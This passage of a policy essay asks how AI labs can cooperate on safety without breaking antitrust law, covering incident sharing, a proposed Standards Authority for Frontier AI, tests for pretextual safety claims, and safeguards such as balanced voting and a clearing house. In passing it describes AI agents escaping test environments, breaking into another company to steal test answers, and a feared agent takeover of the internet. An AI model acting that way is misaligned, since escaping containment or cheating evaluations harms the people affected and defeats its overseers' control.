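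This information has to stay private, because a description of how to defeat a safeguard is also a set of instructions. But the labs can share it with other developers without making it public. If the same trick works on many models, a lab outside the Forum needs the warning as much as a member does. Security researchers often privately warn the maker of a flawed product, even when they have no connection with the company. The Forum would have a better reason to exclude a developer that could not keep the information secret.

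The members' joint work against distillation could also exclude firms. A start-up might send millions of questions to a leading model for an innocent reason, and the lab might mistake it for a copier. If only that lab closes the start-up's account, the start-up can go to a competitor. But if the labs share the names of suspected copiers and all act on them, the start-up could lose access to every leading closed model. Labs can describe a copying method to one another without naming a customer, so they would need a shared blacklist only against copiers who move from lab to lab.

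Anyone outside the Forum would find it hard to prove harm. A developer that never received a warning would not know one had been issued, and a start-up whose account had been closed might never learn that another lab had reported it.

### The proposed standards body

In July 2026, Hassabis proposed a US-led standards body for frontier AI, modelled on FINRA. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* cited people familiar with the matter, who said that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had been discussing one before Amodei's September essay. On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies planned to proceed without government oversight and hoped to launch by early 2027. The provisional name was the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). By early December, no launch, charter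 or list of members had become public.

The companies originally wanted federal oversight. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang had publicly opposed it, according to *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李), a Chinese summary of The Information's reporting. The White House then told the three labs to agree among themselves first. Opposition to a new regulator thus left three competitors planning to write the standards without supervision.

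SAFA would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting accidents and decide who is qualified to audit a lab. It would also turn the labs' existing voluntary promises into standards, according to 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026). The founders would find these standards easy to meet if most of those promises were their own. The planners had not decided whether SAFA would test models itself or leave testing to CAISI, a federal centre that already tests them.

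The planners also had not settled who would run SAFA. They had reportedly approached Sriram Krishnan, who advised the White House on AI until June 2026, about becoming chief executive. Krishnan was previously a partner at a16z, which has campaigned against rules that might entrench the biggest labs, so he would be an odd choice if SAFA were meant to shut out start-ups. 李 lists others under discussion for senior posts, including former Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice, though the planners had not approached all of them. Possible scientific advisers included METR's founder, Beth Barnes, and Paul Christiano, a board member of the OpenAI Foundation. Both know the subject well but could have conflicts of interest, because SAFA might have to judge whether METR is a qualified auditor, and OpenAI would be subject to the standards.

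Who appoints the board and who votes on the standards probably matter more than the choice of chief executive, but neither had become public. FINRA is also a private body, but the Securities and Exchange Commission must approve most of its rules, and a firm that FINRA refuses to admit can appeal to the commission. SAFA as planned in September would have no such overseer. Its members also could not count on antitrust immunity under the Noerr-Pennington doctrine, which the Supreme Court denied to Allied Tube in a case about private standard-setting.

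李 reports that Meta and many open-source developers were not expected to be part of the first evaluations. Their models could still come under the standards later, once they passed a threshold that SAFA would set. Some people in the industry fear that this would create a barrier to entry and that open-source developers would struggle to take part in writing the standards. No standards exist yet, so these fears are about the design and are not evidence of harm.

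SAFA's control over auditors could affect competitors sooner than its standards for models do. Meta promised independent audits when it signed the White House accord, and Illinois will require them from 2028. If officials or customers came to trust only SAFA-approved auditors, Meta would have to choose its auditor from a list drawn up by a body that three of its competitors founded. A new lab might have to wait until one of the few approved auditors was free.

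Some exclusion would follow from SAFA's purpose. An incident report may describe an attack that still works, and anyone who tests an unreleased model learns commercial secrets. But small developers could help design an incident form, or decide what an auditor must know, without seeing any secrets. AI companies already belong to a much more open standards body, the Agentic AI Foundation (2026), which promotes common ways for AI agents to work together and had 305 members by October. Its members gain when more companies adopt the same standards, because their agents can then work with more products. Companies that write a safety standard gain less commercially when a newcomer meets it, and they may lose customers to it.

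## How can genuine safety cooperation be told from a pretext?

Safety is a pretext when it is not the real reason a company wants a measure. Outsiders can rarely prove this, but they can check whether the measure looks designed to reduce a danger. Several tests help, though each can give the wrong answer.

### Does the measure fit the danger?

A company that wants to reduce a danger should be able to specify it, so that experts can examine the claim and everyone can see which products the measure need not affect. One promise in OpenAI's charter does badly on this test. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start assisting it. Felstead points out that the charter does not define such a project. It suggests only that a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance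 of success in the next two years", which describes a competitor's progress rather than a danger. Amodei's fear that a swarm of agents could take over the internet is much more specific, and testers can measure how close models are to having that ability.

A company can use a real danger as a pretext, and a sincere lab may be unable to specify a danger that nobody has seen yet. Before July 2026, few people would have thought to write a rule against agents breaking into another company to steal the answers to a test.

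A measure should also restrict competition no more than safety requires. Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of their coordinated pause. Labs could pause voluntarily under public pressure, sign a contract to pause together, let a shared auditor order the pauses, or pause because the law requires it. The voluntary version restricts competition least, but Felstead thinks it would achieve little. Critics can always think of something milder than what a lab proposes, so a proposal should be compared only with measures that would reduce the danger about as much. Labs often know better than anyone else which measures those are.

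A restraint meant for safety should end when the danger does. A sincere lab wants to resume releasing better models, while a cartel wants the restraint to continue. Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that a credible pause must specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates". The adjudicator matters because labs that decide for themselves when the danger has passed can prolong the restraint. Amodei wants outside evaluators to confirm that companies have taken enough time to make their models safe, which would take part of this decision away from the labs.

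Whether a safety agreement has an expiry date is not strong evidence of whether it is sincere or a pretext. Even a three-month delay can be profitable, and a sincere agreement may have no end date because some dangers do not pass, which is also why nobody expects fire codes to expire.

### Who gains from it?

A measure deserves more suspicion if it mainly burdens its sponsors' competitors. Miller, in the Washington Examiner, compares regulatory capture to brand-name drug companies designing an approval process so costly that generic drugs never reach the market. Checking an AI rule for this requires asking both what each company would pay and whether the rule would force any of them out. The test's main weakness is that some products are more dangerous than others, and a good rule will burden their makers most.

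Antitrust lawyers sometimes ask whether a dominant firm's conduct would make business sense if it did nothing to weaken competition. One can similarly ask whether a lab without market power would want to be bound by a safety measure. Such a lab cannot raise its prices when a competitor struggles, so it would need some other reason, such as fear that one company's accident would discredit them all. The question has to be about a lab that the measure would bind, because a small lab exempt from a slowdown might support it since it could win the leaders' customers.

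This test can wrongly label good measures as pretexts. If an AI accident would mostly harm people who never bought anything from the labs, a small lab might oppose a rule that would save many lives. Groups that sell no models, such as Consumer Reports, may be better guides than small labs.

Labs seldom need to discuss prices or customers to make a model safer. Felstead imagines two labs agreeing not to sell their safest models below a certain price, so that they can pay for safety research. A court could condemn this per se, however good the motive. Abbott, a former general counsel of the FTC, lists several warning signs for officials:

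- agreements on price, output, wages or the division of customers
- restraints unrelated to the project's purpose
- rules that exclude competitors without a technical or investment reason
- exchanges of sensitive commercial information that the project does not need

Discussions about release timing are harder to judge, because a delay can give others time to prepare. Banning all such discussions would prevent these useful delays, and it would still miss some harmful agreements, since labs could agree to make worse products without mentioning a price or a date.

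### Have the sponsors done it alone?

A company that accepts a restraint that puts it at a disadvantage, before its competitors do, gives better evidence of sincerity than one that only asks for rules. OpenAI paused training for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack, according to Kahn (2026). Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, and it put off training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that it also moved more than 100 employees to safety work.

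It is hard to say how much the delay hurt Anthropic. Amodei called it "very substantial", but ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reports an estimate that the company was developing its systems twice as quickly as the year before. At that speed, a project that used to take twelve months would take six, or seven and a half with the delay. Investors did not seem alarmed. Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the day of the announcement, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, although they had fallen the week before and might have recovered anyway.

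Restraint can also benefit the company that practices it. In his November essay, Amodei writes that many recruits joined Anthropic because of its responsible practices, and that other companies became more interested in such practices after losing candidates over them. He also writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. Both claims may be true, but the first means that some apparent sacrifices may be good business.

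A lab's willingness to act alone is a weak test of whether its safety concerns are genuine when the danger comes from the race itself. The July petition quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* describes "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". Anthropic has argued that a lone pause "would change who the front-runner is".

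Suppose two labs are racing and the chance of a disaster is 10 percent. If both slow down, it falls to 4 percent. If only one does, the other builds the dangerous model anyway, and the chance falls only to 9 percent. A sincere lab would agree to a joint slowdown, but if it slowed alone, it could lose most of its business and reduce the risk by only one percentage point. It might reasonably keep racing, and a lab that cared only about profit would do the same.

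Outsiders learn very little from a lab's refusal to slow down unilaterally. Suppose a sincere lab has a 10 percent chance of slowing down unilaterally, and a lab using safety as a pretext has a 1 percent chance. Someone who initially thinks a lab is equally likely to be either kind should raise the probability that it is sincere from 50 to 91 percent if it slows down, but lower it only to 48 percent if it keeps racing.

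The test works much better for dangers that a lab can reduce by itself. A lab whose agents keep escaping from their test environment can fix that environment whatever its competitors do. If it asked for a security law while neglecting its own security, it could not blame competitive pressure for the neglect.

Some cases are hard to classify. Anthropic now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve the next one, but Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. A sincere lab might keep its own wait short because its competitors don't wait at all, but a lab that wanted to burden its competitors might also ask for a longer wait than it had tried itself.

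### Four proposals

The table applies the tests to four proposals.

| Test | Sharing reports of dangerous incidents | Outside evaluators inside labs | Common ceiling on the rate of capability gains | Ban on open-weight release above a capability level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specified danger? | Yes, each report describes one | Partly, evaluators look for many | Only if the ceiling covers a dangerous ability | Yes, if the level measures potential for misuse |
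| Would something less restrictive do? | Probably not | Perhaps periodic audits | Perhaps limits on particular dangerous abilities | Perhaps a delay, or removing the dangerous abilities |
| Who bears the burden? | Every lab, lightly | Every lab, but small ones more heavily | Every lab covered, but fast improvers most | Open-weight developers |
| Would a bound lab without market power support it? | Probably, since it learns from others | Perhaps, if the cost is low | Only if it greatly fears the danger | Unlikely if it releases open weights |
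| Price, customers or timing? | Not if labs leave them out | Not directly, but evaluators may learn about them | Yes, timing | Yes, it limits what customers can get |
| Have labs accepted it alone? | Yes, OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed incidents | Yes, Anthropic | Partly, through Anthropic's delay | Closed labs already comply at no cost |
| Does it lapse? | It hardly needs to | Only if the rule says so | Only if the agreement says so | Only if the level rises as defences improve |

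Sharing incident reports is the clearest case of genuine safety cooperation. Labs can learn from one another's accidents and near misses while still competing fully for customers. The main risk is that a report about an unreleased model also reveals when the model will be ready, but a lab can usually describe what went wrong without giving a date.

Evaluators alone do little to restrict competition. Periodic audits, like those companies promised in the White House accord, would be a milder alternative, but an auditor who visits once a year may not notice a lab ignoring its safety rules between visits. It also matters whether the evaluators are independent and what they tell competing labs.

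A capability ceiling looks most like a pretext if it limits general ability rather than specific dangerous abilities. Amodei's proposed waiting period is narrower because it restricts how a lab uses a new model in its own research. The lab could still sell the model to customers, but the waiting period would slow later models and so still affect competition.

A ban on releasing open-weight models above a capability level burdens only developers who release their weights, but it may be justified because nobody can recall weights after release. The ban would look less like an attempt to shut out competitors if it also covered equally dangerous closed models. A temporary hold would be milder and could be enough, because the same model does less damage once hospitals and banks have fixed the security flaws it can find.

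Counting how many tests a proposal passes would be misleading. An agreement to fix prices should fail even if it passes every other test. If a measure only works when firms adopt it jointly, the fact that none has adopted it alone should count for little against it.

### What antitrust experts told the US Chamber of Commerce

In November 2026 the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, published a survey of antitrust experts on how the law should treat competing AI firms that agree to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities for safety. The experts could answer that existing law can already distinguish narrow safety cooperation from a cartel, or that firms need an exemption or official guidance.

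Most opposed a formal exemption but saw value in guidance. One noted that industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another thought a standard-setting body could handle the problem under existing law. A third wanted government to regulate AI development in advance because the major developers had shown they lack the right incentives. Several favoured business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it would challenge a particular plan. One of them doubted that today's agencies would do this well.

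The sharpest objection came from an expert who opposed letting officials allow as much loss of competition as safety requires. The expert argued that the *Professional Engineers* decision may forbid this trade-off and that antitrust agencies lack the expertise to make it. The expert also warned that if safety could justify a loss of competition, other social goals might soon do so too. The expert still wanted agencies to issue guidance, because they can amend or withdraw it more easily than Congress can repeal an exemption.

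The objection is strong against asking a judge to decide how many lives a slowdown would save. It matters much less for incident reports, because an official can approve them without reducing competition. A common ceiling on capability gains, however, restricts competition by design. Courts that refuse to consider its safety benefit in effect treat that benefit as zero. Guidance doesn't solve the problem, because any official who approves the ceiling has to judge that the benefit is worth the lost competition. The objection is therefore mainly a reason to leave that judgement to Congress, which can pass a safety law and give the technical decisions to people who understand AI.

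The canvass quotes only seven answers, so it is better evidence of which arguments antitrust experts find persuasive than of how many experts hold each view.

### The cost of each mistake

Officials can err by blocking a measure that would have prevented harm or by approving one that entrenches a few firms. How sure they need to be depends on how harmful each mistake would be.

Suppose a three-month delay, if it works, would reduce the chance of a $200 billion cyberattack by 2 percentage points, which is worth $4 billion on average. Suppose also that customers spend $100 billion a year on frontier models, and that less competition leaves them worse off by 10 percent of that, or $2.5 billion over three months. The delay is then worthwhile only if officials think it has at least a 63 percent chance of working. If it also drove out competitors and the same harm to customers lasted five years,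 the cost would be $50 billion, far more than the benefit. An incident-reporting scheme that cost almost nothing would be worth approving even if it probably wouldn't help.

Abbott thinks deterring useful cooperation is the more serious risk in AI, because products and standards that companies never develop are a hidden loss. This is a good argument for joint research and testing but a poor one for a joint slowdown, which can also prevent companies from developing useful products.

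There is little direct evidence of how much cooperation antitrust law has deterred. The International Center for Law & Economics cites a 2025 exercise in which OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, but only ones they had already released. The example comes from Felstead, who calls fear of regulators only a potential reason for that limit. The two companies have also tested some of each other's models before release, so any such fear has not prevented this testing entirely.

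The two mistakes also hurt different people. Approving a cartel harms customers and would-be competitors, while anyone might be a victim of an accident that a blocked measure would have prevented. Officials can approve a blocked measure later as the evidence improves, unless the accident happens first. They can also repeal a harmful measure, but some competitors may have closed by then, and the firms that gained will have more money to lobby against repeal.

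## Which safeguards would keep safety cooperation from restraining competition?

No single safeguard would be enough, because each blocks a different kind of harm. Open membership helps a start-up that would otherwise miss a security warning, but it doesn't stop members from agreeing to delay their models. The most important safeguards are probably those that keep labs from learning one another's plans and from controlling the vote on a standard. A cartel needs to know its members' plans, and labs that control the vote could use the standard to shut out a competitor.

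### Who may join and who may vote

Open membership prevents a safety body from excluding competitors. It could admit any developer able to keep the body's warnings secret, publish the conditions for joining, and let rejected applicants appeal to someone outside the industry.

Open membership alone does not protect competition, because one side can fill a meeting with its own voters, as the steel companies did when they kept plastic conduit out of the electrical code. It can even make things worse if the body limits what its members may sell, because a cartel's main weakness is the competitors outside it. If Meta and Moonshot joined a body that set a common release schedule, customers would have almost no other suppliers. A body that only shares warnings, however, should have as many members as possible.

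Balanced voting stops one group from writing the rules for everyone. The electrical code's expert panel was already balanced, but a simple majority at the open meeting could overrule it. Limiting each company to one vote would probably have preserved the panel's decision. If all 155 of Allied's recruits voted against plastic conduit, counting them as one vote would have changed the result from 394–390 to about 240–390. Requiring a two-thirds majority to overrule the panel would probably have preserved the decision too, since the steel companies' side won only 50.3 percent of the vote.

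An AI standards body could give four votes to frontier labs, four to smaller and open-weight developers, and four to customers, independent researchers and consumer groups. If a standard needed eight of the twelve votes to pass, the frontier labs couldn't pass one alone or block one that everyone else supported.

Members may be less independent than this balance suggests, though. A start-up that depends on a lab's investment may vote with that lab, and so may a researcher who hopes to work there. The body should make members declare such ties, and it should pay for technical staff who answer to the non-industry members. Even then, the labs will know more than anyone else about their unreleased models.

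### Publishing rules and minutes

Published standards make it harder to reject a competitor without good reason. Before each vote, the standards body would publish the proposed rule and the evidence of danger behind it. Afterwards, it would publish each member's vote and reasons. A small developer could design its model to comply, and an outside expert could suggest a less restrictive rule. Meeting minutes would also give courts a record of what the labs discussed.

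Labs can get around a requirement to keep minutes by settling everything on the phone beforehand, so that the minutes record only a formal vote. Detailed minutes can also do harm if they describe an attack that still works or reveal each lab's plans to the others.

### How transparency raised the price of concrete

Denmark's competition authority found in the 1990s that publishing information can weaken competition. Makers of ready-mixed concrete posted list prices but gave customers confidential discounts, which averaged 25 to 31 percent. In October 1993 the authority decided to collect invoice prices for two grades of concrete from 18 plants and publish each plant's prices. It hoped builders would use the figures to shop around.

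Instead, prices rose by 15 to 20 percent within a year, while inflation was only 1 to 2 percent, as Albaek, Møllgaard and Overgaard found in *Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination?* (1997). They argue that a plant could previously win a contract by secretly cutting its price, but once the authority published the figures, competitors could see the cut and match it, which made discounts less worthwhile. The first figures came out on 8 April 1994, and between April and July prices at four plants around Aarhus, Denmark, jumped by 20 to 25 percent. These plants' prices had differed from their average by up to 30 percent, but ended up within about 4 percent of it.

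Other explanations for the price rise fit less well. The plants had plenty of spare capacity to meet the recovery in construction. In 1987 they made over 50 percent more concrete than in 1994 while using only about 41 percent of their capacity. The price of cement, the most important ingredient, fell. Prices also rose much less around Copenhagen, where the authority's sample covered only half of the plants.

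The study lacks a comparison with regions where the authority published no prices, and it lacks prices from before 1994 because the authority would not share the ones it had. The region around Aarhus accounts for about 70 percent of the national index, so the headline figure mostly describes one local market. But the authority concluded that the gap between list prices and actual prices had narrowed only because actual prices rose, and it officially ended publication in December 1996. Albaek and colleagues also cite research finding that American rail freight rates rose after Congress made railways disclose their contract terms.

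The Danish figures were public and about three months old, but competitors could still use them. They were reliable because they came from invoices. Albaek and colleagues doubt that the industry's trade association could have collected equally reliable figures, because a firm that gives secret discounts has a reason to lie about them. Evaluators working inside AI labs could produce figures as reliable as the Danish ones, so it matters a great deal who receives them.

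A safety body should publish its rules and the reasons for them without sharing labs' plans with their competitors. A published rule that no lab may sell a model able to guide an amateur through making a pathogen helps small developers comply, and it doesn't reveal when Google will release its next model. A quarterly table of each lab's training runs and expected launch dates would show every lab how hard the others were competing, even if the table were public. A lab can still announce its own prices and products to customers, who need that information to choose.

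### Keeping plans from competitors

An independent clearing house could collect sensitive information and pass on only what other developers need. If a lab reports that an agent escaped from a test environment, the clearing house can describe the flaw without naming the lab or the model.

Statistics are harder to share safely. American antitrust agencies' guidance for health care accepted surveys run by a third party if the data was more than three months old and each figure combined data from at least five providers, none of which accounted for more than a quarter of it. The agencies withdrew that guidance in 2023. The Danish figures would have failed its test because they showed each plant separately. There are only about five frontier labs, so few figures about them could pass. The clearing house should therefore publish no statistics on their research or release plans.

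A clearing house can also become the centre of a cartel. In 2023 the Justice Department sued Agri Stats, a data company, alleging that its detailed reports helped meat processors compete less. Agri Stats sold the reports to processors but not to their customers. The labs should therefore not choose the head of an AI clearing house, and its staff should have to wait a year or two after leaving before they can work for a lab.

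A ban on discussing prices, customers or launch dates blocks the most direct kind of collusion. Members would agree a written agenda, and a competition lawyer could end any discussion that strayed from it. The ban does not cover private conversations, and labs can sometimes work out a date that nobody mentions. If every model spends 30 days with the same testers, a lab that hears the testers are busy from 1 March can expect a competitor's launch in April. The testers should keep their schedule secret. For the same reason, labs should give advance notice of a launch only to those who need to prepare for it, not to competitors.

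Government observers make it riskier to slip a commercial deal into a safety meeting, especially if they can read members' messages about the agreement. Observers need to understand competition as well as AI, since in Denmark officials themselves supplied the information that firms used. Labs may treat an observer's silence as approval, so the rules should state that it isn't.

Observers would be less of a risk if they had no vote. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* considers having the government set limits for each company based on how risky its AI is. This would reward companies for choosing safer methods, and the group thinks it would be ideal if done well. But it warns that the system would be more vulnerable to government malice or incompetence, because judgements of risk are subjective.

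### Helping small developers

Exemptions keep fixed costs from driving out start-ups, but they don't help mid-sized developers just above the coverage threshold. The body could help both by offering free safety tests, report templates and cheap access to auditors. Felstead adds that pooling computing power for safety work could support smaller labs.

A start-up that accepts help from a competitor, such as testing its model on Google's chips, may reveal what it is building. The body should therefore provide the help itself and charge members in proportion to revenue. If the body cost $20 million a year and its members had combined revenue of $100 billion, a developer with revenue of $50 million would pay $10,000. Exempt developers should also be allowed to take the tests, since some customers may refuse to buy from a developer that has not passed them.

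### Expiry and review

An expiry date keeps a restraint from continuing out of inertia after the danger has passed. It works only if members must present new evidence to renew the agreement, and it cannot prevent a short pact that is profitable from the start.

Expiry dates can also end useful cooperation by accident. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies that exchange warnings about cyberattacks, expired at the end of September 2025, and Congress did not revive it until November. A limit on products should lapse automatically, but a warning system should at least finish handling the reports it has already received.

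A later review can find effects that nobody expected. Before the agreement starts, the reviewers should collect data and choose a comparison, which the Danish researchers could not do. They also need to check whether prices fell more slowly than they would have without the agreement. If the price of AI of a given quality normally falls by 40 percent a year but falls by only 25 percent under an agreement, then after a year customers pay $75 for what used to cost $100 and would otherwise have cost $60. The main weakness of a review is that it may come after a competitor has closed.

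### With or without an exemption

A safety body could adopt most of these safeguards without any change in the law. Whether the labs also need protection from antitrust lawsuits is a harder question. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported that the idea had reached Congress by September.

*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the labs' request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". It proposes instead a structure for the safety talks that would last "until real leadership arrives in Washington". Without an exemption, customers could still sue for triple damages, which is important if officials are reluctant to act.

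Felstead favours legal protection with conditions. One proposal is to amend the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, under which courts judge research ventures by the rule of reason. Ventures that notify the government are also liable only for actual damages instead of triple damages. The law does not protect limits on output, so Felstead would add an exception for pauses that respond to a specific safety trigger, such as a newly discovered dangerous capability. The labs would have to agree on the pause through a "transparent, time-limited, and reviewable process".

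Felstead also supports an exemption for sharing information, modelled on the 2015 cybersecurity law. A draft by the Law Reform Institute would protect exchanges of "information or assistance" meant to prevent, investigate or mitigate a risk from a frontier model. The Justice Department and FTC could still ask a court to stop anticompetitive conduct. But the protection depends on the labs' purpose, which outsiders can rarely prove, and "assistance" could cover a great deal. The cybersecurity law is safer because it expressly does not permit price fixing, market division or exchanges about future competitive planning, and an AI version should include the same list.

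Guidance from the antitrust agencies would be quicker than legislation. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, wants it to cover safety testing, standards and some kinds of information sharing. The agencies' previous guidelines, which they withdrew in December 2024, presumed most collaborations were lawful if the members together held no more than 20 percent of the market. Research projects also qualified for this presumption if at least three independent competitors were doing similar work. The leading labs together would exceed the 20 percent limit, which relied on competitors outside the collaboration to protect customers.

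Labs could also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter on a particular plan, as ProMarket's essay on Project Glasswing recommends. Neither guidance nor a letter would stop customers or state attorneys general from suing.

The two packages are more alike than they seem. Felstead also rejects a general exemption and wants a narrow mechanism that cannot become "cover for ordinary collusion". Felstead accepts that labs can probably test one another's models and share incident reports under existing law. An exemption for that work would mainly reduce lawyers' fears, so Hanley and Rao's approach seems sufficient there.

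A joint pause is an agreement to release nothing, so it restricts output however well the labs structure their talks. It would therefore need either an exception like Felstead's or a law that requires the labs to stop. Felstead considers legislation the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term.

### A worked agreement

Suppose developers agree to report whenever an AI agent escapes from a test environment or attacks a real system. Any developer that can keep the reports secret may join. The twelve-vote board described above sets the rules, and an independent clearing house handles the reports. Before starting, the members ask the Justice Department for a business review letter.

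| Information | Clearing house | Government | Other developers | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full incident report | Yes | Yes, CAISI | No | No |
| Warning about the flaw | Yes | Yes | Within a day, if it may affect them | After 90 days |
| Name of the lab | Yes | Yes | After 90 days | After 90 days |
| Unannounced prices and launch dates | No | Not under this agreement | No | No |
| Rules, votes and reasons | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
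| Minutes | Yes | Yes, including competition officials | Yes, without secret details | Yes, without secret details |

Suppose a lab's agent escapes on 1 March through a flaw in widely used software. The lab has 72 hours to report the escape to the clearing house. Within another day, the clearing house warns the software's maker and every developer that may be at risk, including those that never joined. In early June it publishes a summary that names the lab but leaves out the model's name, its test scores and any details that would still help an attacker. Customers can then compare the labs' safety records, which gives the labs a reason to compete on safety.

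A lab may stay silent to avoid being named. Large developers will gain less from silence after New York's law takes effect in January 2027, because they will have to report critical incidents to the state anyway. Competitors may also guess which lab a warning came from if only one lab uses the affected software. The risk of being identified is worth taking when the warning could prevent another escape.

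The agreement does not require any lab to delay a model. A lab that reads a warning decides for itself whether to hold back a release, and it is not allowed to tell the other members its decision.

The agreement starts on 1 January 2027 and lapses on 31 December 2028. In mid-2028 an outside economist checks whether non-members received warnings as quickly as members did, and whether the gaps between the labs' releases have grown since 2026. The board can then renew the agreement for up to two years, but it needs at least eight votes and must publish its reasons. If the board doesn't renew it, the clearing house stops accepting reports but still sends out warnings about flaws that labs have already reported.
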